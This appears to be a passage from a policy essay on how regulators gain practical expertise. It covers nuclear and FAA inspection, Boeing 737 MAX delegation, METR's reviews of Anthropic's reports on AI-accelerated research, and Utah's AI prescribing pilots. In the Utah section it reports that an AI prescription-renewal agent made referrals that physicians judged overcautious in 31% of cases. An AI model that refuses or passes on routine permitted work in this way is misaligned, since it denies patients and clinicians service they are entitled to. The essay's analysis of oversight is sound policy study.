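violations recorded = faults present × share noticed × share written down.

Suppose a well-run factory has ten faults. A skilled inspector notices 80% of them and records three quarters of those, for a total of six. A badly run factory has 30 faults, but its inspector notices only 40% and records half of those, also a total of six. The two factories look equally good in the reports. If the skilled inspector then takes over at the badly run factory, the number of recorded faults there rises from six to 18, although nothing in the factory has changed.

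The share of problems that inspectors record can change when a regulator changes its rules. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), a memo to the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that the NRC approved new criteria in March 2026 for deciding when a finding is more than minor. If inspectors report fewer findings in 2027, the new criteria may be the only reason. The count also ignores severity, so a missing first-aid kit counts the same as a locked fire exit.

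Recalls are a better measure because they are closer to actual harm and, as Ball argues, hard to manipulate. They are imperfect, since a company that looks hard for defects may recall more products than one that ignores them. Measured by recalls, the benefit of general experience is uncertain. In most of the models in Ball and colleagues' appendix, the effect of one more inspection at other plants rounds to zero. In a model that compares each inspection only with others by the same investigator, each additional inspection elsewhere was associated with a recall rate about 1% lower. The average investigator had done about 23 inspections elsewhere, so the total effect could be worthwhile, but it depends on the choice of model.

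So there is fairly good evidence that inspectors in regular practice report more, and much weaker evidence that their practice makes products safer.

AI regulators could directly measure the share of problems that inspectors notice, which is hard to do in a factory. An agency could test its own staff on known cases, much as UK AISI tested its AI monitor. It could mix transcripts containing known misbehaviour with ordinary ones and record which staff find them. It should also count false alarms, because someone who flags every transcript would find all the misbehaviour. Testing both staff who have built agents and staff who have not would begin to fill the empty column in the table.

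### Inspectors who are pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires its inspectors to have practical experience of the work they regulate. Operations inspectors, who check pilots and airlines' flight operations, must be qualified pilots with flying experience. Maintenance inspectors have a background in maintaining aircraft.

The FAA hires only pilots as inspectors for check flights because they have seconds to judge whether a pilot's late correction was untidy or dangerous. The benefit of this rule is hard to measure, since there are no inspectors who can't fly to compare them with. The rule also doesn't address aircraft design, which is a large part of aviation safety. Knowing how to fly an aircraft doesn't qualify anyone to check its design, and for that the FAA relies on designees, who are manufacturers' own engineers.

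The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a rule that inspectors must have run agents for real users. Far fewer people have done this than have flown aircraft, and their experience would go out of date sooner. A regulator could more easily require inspectors to run and test current agents every few months. Macher and colleagues' finding that only inspections from the previous year counted gives this requirement some support.

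### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC relies on inspectors' long familiarity with one site. Every US nuclear plant has at least two full-time inspectors with an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. NRC inspectors also train on simulators of reactor control rooms, where they can see failures they may never see at a real plant. The NRC uses simulators to check its part-time examiners too. At least every two years, a senior colleague must watch each one test reactor operators in a simulated scenario.

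A resident inspector knows which pump always makes an odd noise and which manager plays down bad news. The NRC tries to stop this familiarity from turning into partiality. Under its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A manager must watch each inspector at work once a year if practicable, and must record in the annual appraisal how objective the inspector is. The NRC tells managers to look for antagonism towards the company as well as favouritism, and to ask whether the inspector independently verifies what the company says.

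The NRC (2013) also limited residents to seven years at one plant. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*) because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025) explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that residents live near their plants and had to move at least every seven years under the old limit. Neither document discusses whether inspectors notice less the longer they stay at a plant.

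The planned evaluation will not settle this either, because Safford's memo asks for an assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention. The NRC also tracks both under its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024). It does have a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which it rated red, the worst rating, for 2025. The agency blamed that year's government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, although this was an improvement.

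Resident inspectors will also see fewer visiting inspectors. The changes of March 2026, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justifies the cut by citing the plants' improved performance over 25 years. According to Herrera's memo, a team of engineering inspectors will visit every three years instead of every year, and residents will take over some checks from visiting specialists. The memo orders refresher training for inspectors but only asks staff to "consider" a formal process for assessing whether the training works.

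The medical device figures suggest that outsiders' visits matter most where the regular inspector stays longest. The figures don't transfer directly to a nuclear plant, because an FDA investigator visits occasionally while a resident inspector is there every working day. The NRC has lengthened residents' stays and cut outsiders' visits at about the same time. It plans to review their combined effect, and says it could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly.

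### Rotation at AI companies

An inspector assigned to one AI company would learn which logs it keeps, which team to ask and what its agents normally do. Anyone who rotates away takes this knowledge with them. To reduce this loss at nuclear fuel plants, the NRC (2026) normally allows about three months for the old and new resident inspectors to overlap. Its *Senior Resident Inspector Site Turnover Checklist* has the new inspector meet the plant's managers and review two years of allegations.

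Adding one newcomer to a familiar team may not be enough to restore a fresh view. Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had been to the factory before, and those teams still found slightly less than teams with no returning members. Alternating between two separate teams may work better. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so a regulator could do this with two or three small teams that trade companies. Each team would then arrive having recently seen how a competitor does things.

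## Relying on the manufacturer's engineers: the aviation case

Visiting inspectors could not check the whole design of a modern airliner, even if the FAA rotated them well. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), assessing a new model takes hundreds of highly qualified people several years. Most of those people work for the manufacturer. Aviation is therefore a long-running test of the main alternative to hands-on regulators, in which the agency relies on the practical experience of the companies it oversees.

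### Who the designees are

A designee is someone the FAA authorises to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Congress first allowed this in the 1920s. According to *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), the designees who are engineers are employed by the manufacturer, usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and work on the aircraft they assess. They oversee tests, review calculations and drawings, and decide whether a part complies. Because the manufacturer pays them, the FAA can use far more of them than it could afford to employ. In 2004 there were about 13,400 designees of all kinds, including some who carried out pilot tests and medical examinations.

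Formally, the FAA keeps the important decisions. It writes the regulations, designs the tests, decides how to analyse the results and makes the final finding that an aircraft complies.

For decades the FAA chose each engineer, usually from names the manufacturer put forward, and then trained and supervised them. In the 2000s it began to authorise whole company units instead, under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's unit dates from 2009. Boeing selected the unit's engineers, who reported to Boeing managers, so the FAA supervised the organisation and had less to do with the individual engineers.

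### Downer's argument

John Downer, a British sociologist, thinks the FAA could not do this work itself even with unlimited money. His argument starts with bird-strike tests, in which engineers fire dead birds into running jet engines.

Before the FAA approves a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, so engineers first have to agree where that is. On most modern engines it is the front edge of a fan blade. On others it may be the root of the blade, or the danger may be that the blade twists and strikes the next one. Changing the weight or speed of the bird can move the weak point.

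Even the speed of the bird test is disputed. The FAA requires 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner taking off or landing. Critics want 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that the slower test is harsher because the blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved this. Writing a speed into a regulation doesn't settle who is right about fan blades, and speed is only one setting in one test of one part of the aircraft.

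Downer then argues that making such judgments requires working closely with the technology. People who have spent years on an engine know which assumptions are shaky, and much of what they know is tacit. FAA staff do not build engines, so they lack this experience. With a bigger budget, the FAA could hire more staff, but in Downer's view they would still be outsiders.

He concludes that the FAA turns a technical problem into a social one by judging the people who assess the aircraft. It considers who is careful, who gives in to pressure, and whose doubts other engineers share. He calls this "second-order" regulation. It depends on what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, since FAA staff can follow the engineers' talk and gossip without being able to design an aircraft. He finds that regulators in other fields also judge the people doing the work. A regulator at Britain's Ministry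 of Defence told an interviewer that one company could contain teams he would trust with safety-critical work and others he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". An oil industry regulator asked contractors not to replace key people without consulting him.

### What the staffing figures show

The number of designees per member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about 3 in March 1980 to 11 in 1992. In some sections dealing with the most complex systems, it passed 30. The FAA also delegated work it had meant to keep. An internal review in 1989 found that it had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's advanced flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements. The branches responsible for advanced computers delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans. Branches that dealt with older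 subjects, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the FAA delegated 90% to 95% of all certification work.

These figures fit Downer's theory, but they fit a more ordinary explanation equally well, which is that the FAA did not hire or train enough people who understood computers. Some of his own evidence suggests this. The FAA identified 23 fields in which it needed a resident specialist, authorised 11 posts and filled eight. Auditors later reviewed the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, though many had taken management courses.

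The lawsuit over Toyota's software also counts against the strong version of the argument. Michael Barr's team had not written Toyota's code, yet after 18 months with it they found a basic mistake in what Toyota had told NASA. Outsiders can evidently learn a system well enough to correct the insiders' account of it. An airliner is much bigger than an engine computer, though, and nobody could spend 18 months on every part. It seems more likely that a regulator could learn a few critical systems this well than that it could never learn any.

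### Whose interests designees serve

A designee answers to both the manufacturer, which pays, and the FAA, which relies on the findings. Several official reviews have mostly dismissed the worry about divided loyalty, on the grounds that crashes ruin manufacturers. This argument has some merit. After a run of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines abandoned the DC-10, few bought its successor, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing.

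Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer risks the whole company on a new model, which probably affects how much safety risk it accepts. The interests of companies and passengers also differ once a crash has happened. Smoke hoods and backward-facing seats would save lives in survivable crashes, but airlines dislike the cost and fear putting off customers, and the FAA has not required them.

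Aircraft design has had a good safety record under delegation, though delegation may not be the reason. A failure of the aircraft's design or systems caused one in eight of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 that had an identified cause.

The designees may not deserve most of the credit. Downer points out in his later paper that no test could establish the reliability that aviation demands. A common requirement for a critical part is an average of a billion hours between failures, and a single test rig would have to run for over 114,000 years to show that. Engineers instead rely on duplicate parts to reach the required figure by calculation. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But two identical parts can fail for the same reason, in which case multiplying their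 chances of failure gives the wrong answer.

He thinks airliners are safe because manufacturers build many nearly identical aircraft, learn from years of service and change designs slowly. If he is right, delegation would be least reliable when a manufacturer adds something new that the service record does not cover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilot's input. MCAS relied on a single sensor, with no second reading to check it against. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the aircraft was grounded for 20 months, according to *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification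 of 737 MAX* (2021).

The FAA had missed the flaws during certification in 2015 and 2016, according to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. During the project, the agency had delegated approval of MCAS to Boeing. Boeing then made the software more powerful, and AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the company did not submit documents on the changes.

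The fullest official account of the regulator's side comes from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is more worrying than a finding that somebody broke the rules, because the process had allowed a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Its guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing models, where Downer's account of aviation safety would lead us to expect trouble.

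The auditors also found problems with staffing and independence. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and its engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising Boeing's unit. The unit's structure also left its members without enough independence, since the same engineer could work on a design and then approve it for the FAA.

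A good deal of evidence indicates that Boeing's managers pressured designees. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the designees who responded had perceived undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases alleging pressure on or interference with members of its unit, as Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had ignored warnings from its own specialist engineers.

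Running tests itself did not protect the FAA from Boeing's influence either. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This happened while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again, when the aircraft was under close scrutiny.

### The 2020 law and what followed

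Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation and changed the terms.

The FAA must now approve each engineer whom a manufacturer selects for its unit, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. For new and critical features, it may not delegate the finding of compliance until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them, and they face larger fines for pressuring unit members. Regulators who work by judging people need to know who those people are, and the law gives back to the FAA some of what it lost when company units replaced individual designees.

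The law also ordered a review of the company units by outside experts. The FAA published their report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against the unit's members, but that they could still do so, for example through decisions about pay.

Boeing has since recovered some of its powers. In 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years, and in September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Under the new arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a good way to delegate, because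 FAA inspectors keep doing the work they supervise, and a difference in results between Boeing's weeks and the FAA's would be a warning.

Other reforms have been slow. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but the OIG's website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, which determines how much of a modified aircraft has to meet current standards. That was one of the central problems with the MAX.

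### Did delegation fail, or the lack of skill behind it?

Boeing had engineers who understood the technology and raised concerns, but they had no safe way to be heard, and the regulator didn't know enough to seek them out. The case is therefore weaker evidence than is often claimed that companies can't check themselves.

More skill at the FAA would probably have helped. A flight-control engineer with time to study MCAS might well have asked what would happen if its one sensor failed. But an engineer can only ask about software the manufacturer has described, and Boeing had not submitted documents on the changes. Knowledge also does not guarantee action. The FAA learned a good deal about MCAS after the first crash but left the aircraft in service for another four months, until the second crash.

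In-house skill, information and independence all failed at once, so this one case can't show how much each mattered. Comparing FAA branches that delegated a lot with branches that delegated little could show more, but Downer's figures cover only the amount of delegation, not the mistakes that followed. The most defensible reading is that a regulator can delegate most of the checking if it keeps enough skilled people to recognise which parts it should not delegate. On the MAX, they would have had to see that a small addition to an old aircraft deserved more attention than hundreds of routine items, and no list of rules will reliably pick out such an addition in advance.

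### AI developers' reports on themselves

AI companies already do much of what designees do. Before or after releasing a model, a developer's staff test it, judge the danger and publish a report on whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses and pays the people who write it. In aviation, an agency can withhold a certificate if it does not believe the designees. Usually no one with that kind of power reviews an AI developer's report, although outside evaluators have begun to review some.

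The reviews suggest that someone with hands-on experience needs to check these reports. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

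METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A company can reach the right conclusion about its product with a poor argument. A regulator who checks only whether the conclusion is true will accept the same kind of argument next time, when the conclusion may be wrong.

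A second report from Anthropic, in August, shows what a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

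The wording mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Even the most skilled reader of the public version could not have made this objection, because the numbers behind it were private.

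### METR inside Anthropic

Companies have started to offer evaluators closer access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see the private material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees got desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

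The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examined how much AI, including agents that write code and run experiments, was speeding up the development of better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

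Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure had been 1.3 times or three times.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are can produce estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4.

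METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the central figure is right and the causes simply add up, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR based its estimate on private data and conversations with the researchers, so no benchmark could have produced it. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of work, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI's help they now tried far more.

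The interviews also helped METR to discount some of what it heard. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can set up experiments 12 times as fast and still have to wait for the computers, or find that none of the ideas works. An official new to the field could easily have reported the figure without that caveat.

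### What the access did not yield

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving, and details of what might slow progress down. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

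This may be a good reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the public can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or saves the company from embarrassment. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

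Readers are thus in the position that Downer describes for the FAA. They can't assess the evidence, so they have to assess METR. In its favour, METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It had also publicly criticised Anthropic's earlier reports. But midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR itself notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

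Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. According to Gyges, METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some AI company employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. The most serious point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so the comparison with bank supervisors fails. Gyges wrote before the assessment appeared, and its findings were less comfortable for Anthropic than this criticism would suggest, but they don't show that METR has any authority Anthropic can't revoke.

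| Arrangement | Who selects the examiners | Who pays them | What happens if they object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual designees | The FAA, usually from the manufacturer's nominees | The manufacturer | The FAA can refuse approval |
| Boeing's unit before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA can refuse approval, if it hears of the objection |
| Boeing's unit under the 2020 law | Boeing, with FAA approval of each person | Boeing | The FAA can refuse approval, and fine Boeing for pressure |
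| METR at Anthropic | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | METR, apart from free use of models | METR can publish, subject to redactions |

The terms of access also vary between projects. For the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. "Independently evaluated" could describe both this and the eleven-week assessment, so a regulator that accepts outside evaluations should ask what information the evaluators had and who could edit what they wrote.

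A government agency would not have to accept these limits. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that competitors might learn from the details. That is a reason not to publish them, but not a reason to withhold them from officials bound to secrecy. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was grateful to Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and suggested that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report.

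Getting the file would be easier than interpreting it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still quite uncertain how to put it together. An agency whose staff had never done such work would have to ask METR or Anthropic what the file meant. A few experienced staff could recalculate the 1.97, question the researchers behind the 80%, and decide which parts of Anthropic's account to take on trust.

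## Learning from sandboxes and from using agents at work

A regulator with few experienced staff can also learn by running a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out products under the regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The firm may get to sell something the law would otherwise forbid, and the regulator sees how the product works with real customers. Officials can get practice more cheaply by using AI agents in their own work.

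### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that they get a treatment plan within about 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence, so Nolla needed an exemption from the state.

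Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the sandbox, but the agency that regulates the profession must also agree to each exemption. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, independent clinicians and an advisory network review the proposal, and a working group from the state's medical board comments on it. Most applicants have to revise their proposals several times. A company can suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them.

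Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must refuse or hand over anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The office calls these rules "hard stops". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and states that the exemption is not an endorsement.

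Physician supervision loosens over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or that the AI handed to a human. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before the end of December 2026.

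Nolla sends the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports. It must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such an event returns every prescription to physician review. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Outside auditors review the system's decision logs, with patients' identities removed, and test its safeguards.

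The agreement lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by up to a year each time. When it ends, the old rule applies to Nolla again. The office keeps the reports and tells the legislature each year what it has found and which laws it would change.

### What the review stages can detect

Whether these stages protect patients depends partly on how many mistakes a review of this size can find. As with repeated attempts to break into a server, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, where p is here the AI's error rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

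p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The table assumes one decision per patient and a reviewer who spots every mistake. It counts the first 100 patients among the 500, though KSL reports the second stage as about 500 further patients. Using KSL's count would change the results only slightly. The last row shows the results if the service grew to 1,000 patients a month.

| Cases reviewed | Highest error rate compatible with zero mistakes | Chance of seeing a mistake if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
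|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| All 500 patients in the first two stages | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |
| One month's 10% sample of 1,000 patients | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |

So even if the first stage turned up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 33. The second stage narrows this uncertainty a good deal, but by then a physician sees a mistake only after the AI has issued the prescription. That seems acceptable for an acne cream but would be a poor design for insulin.

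In the third stage, if the service had 1,000 patients a month, an error rate of 0.1% would produce about nine wrong prescriptions in the remaining nine months of the first year. The monthly samples would have a 59% chance of containing at least one of them. Because a physician reviews every case with a side effect, the sample matters most for mistakes nobody complains about, such as treating a rash as acne when it is something else.

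These figures are optimistic because reviewers miss some mistakes. If physicians notice 80% of mistakes, a clean first stage is compatible with a true error rate of 3.7% instead of 3%. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may also be inclined to agree with it.

The hard stops are even more difficult to check this way. Utah requires that the system miss none of them, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether it works. Suppose five pregnant women apply during the first stage and the system correctly stops all five. The true rate of missed pregnancies could still be as high as 45%. Waiting for more pregnant applicants would be slow and would put them at risk. Running 300 invented pregnant patients through the software would be much better. If it missed none, the highest plausible miss rate would fall to about 1%. Nolla's chief medical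 adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. An official would need to know how many of those should have triggered each hard stop, and whether the system that passed is the one patients are using.

The 95% agreement requirement is also weaker than it sounds. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases. A system whose true rate of disagreement with physicians was 8% would pass about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate was exactly 5% would fail about 38% of the time. A physician may also disagree with a prescription that another physician would have written.

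Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI only renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Setting these thresholds takes a lot of judgment. The stricter standard may be sensible because a mistake with an antidepressant can do more harm than one with an acne cream, and doctors probably agree more often about renewals than about which cream to try first.

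*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticised an earlier pilot as part of an approach in which companies set their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance only after release. The state's power to reject a benchmark partly addresses this criticism, and it is more useful if somebody at the office can do the arithmetic above and ask for the test on invented patients.

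### What Utah learned from an earlier pilot

Nolla's pilot is too new to show what the state will learn, but the pilot Bressman criticised has been running longer. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

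Utah released data from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing every case. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Per 1,000 cases, that is about 65 recommended renewals that the physician would not yet have approved and 87 overcautious referrals.

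The 91% figure would fail the 95% standard that Utah later set for Nolla. But the AI office reported in its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. If that is right, 95% agreement may be more than two physicians would reach on these cases. A regulator could hardly have known this without running the pilot, and it is useful to know before putting a number into law.

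The office also changed the pilot's rules. At first, Doctronic could ask for lighter supervision after physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total. With 192 drugs, that averages little more than one prescription per drug, and many drugs might not have come up at all. The office now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs from the list, had a third party validate the company's data and clarified the liability terms. These changes are better evidence of learning than a statement that the sandbox gave officials "insights", because anyone can compare the old and new rules.

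Some of the learning came from a dispute with the state medical board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, having heard of the agreement only after the state had made it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires clinical judgment and that people with medical backgrounds must review all proposals before they start. The next day, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were still checking every recommendation. The state did not suspend the pilot, but the board now has a working group that sees proposals in advance, and its members took part in developing Nolla's pilot.

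The AI office needed the board's practical experience of prescribing but had not used it. Experience of AI would not have filled that gap. At least two kinds of expert need to check an agent that works in a regulated profession, and an agency may find it easier to borrow one of them from another part of government than to hire from industry.

The slides also included a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Each proposal needs its own hard stops, benchmarks and list of permitted actions, so approvals could easily leave a small office little time to study the results.

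In November 2026, the office published a draft of a permanent law for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or treat without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them. Nolla's first stage would probably pass this test, but its later stages would not. The state had already had to make a similar distinction for its pilots, which suggests that the experience helped with the drafting.

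### Who does the learning

Utah's records are unusually informative. What firms get out of a sandbox is easier to count than what officials learn, and the figures agencies publicise are often about firms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, opened one of the first sandboxes in 2016. When the FCA (2026) announced its latest group of firms for AI testing, it reported that applications to its sandbox and a related service had risen by 49% in a year. Firms evidently value these services, but the figure does not measure whether the FCA's supervisors have become better at spotting a dangerous product.

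Von Knebel doubts that they necessarily do. Running a sandbox can cost six figures or more, and each one is temporary, so the agency may not retain the knowledge. Participants may also get preferential treatment.

The FCA's newer scheme, AI Live Testing, is closer to what an overseer of agents would need, because firms test AI in real markets with the FCA's guidance. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) set out plans for two groups of about five to ten firms. The first included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and looked at uses such as financial advice and complaint handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The second began testing in April 2026. Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* reports that its projects include "agentic payments", in which an agent pays for things on a customer's behalf.

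The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a private company that the FCA describes as a specialist in automated testing that provides independent technical evidence. Using a partner is a reasonable way to start quickly, but it affects who gets practice at testing. If Advai's engineers build the tests and examine the failures while FCA staff read the reports, FCA staff will learn how to talk about testing but not how to do it. The FCA could keep more of the skill in-house by having its own staff work on some of the tests.

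The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It would be especially useful if it listed the supervisory decisions that staff now make differently. Better still, the FCA could give the same difficult application to staff who worked on the scheme and staff who did not, and compare the problems each group finds.

### A sandbox designed for the regulator's questions
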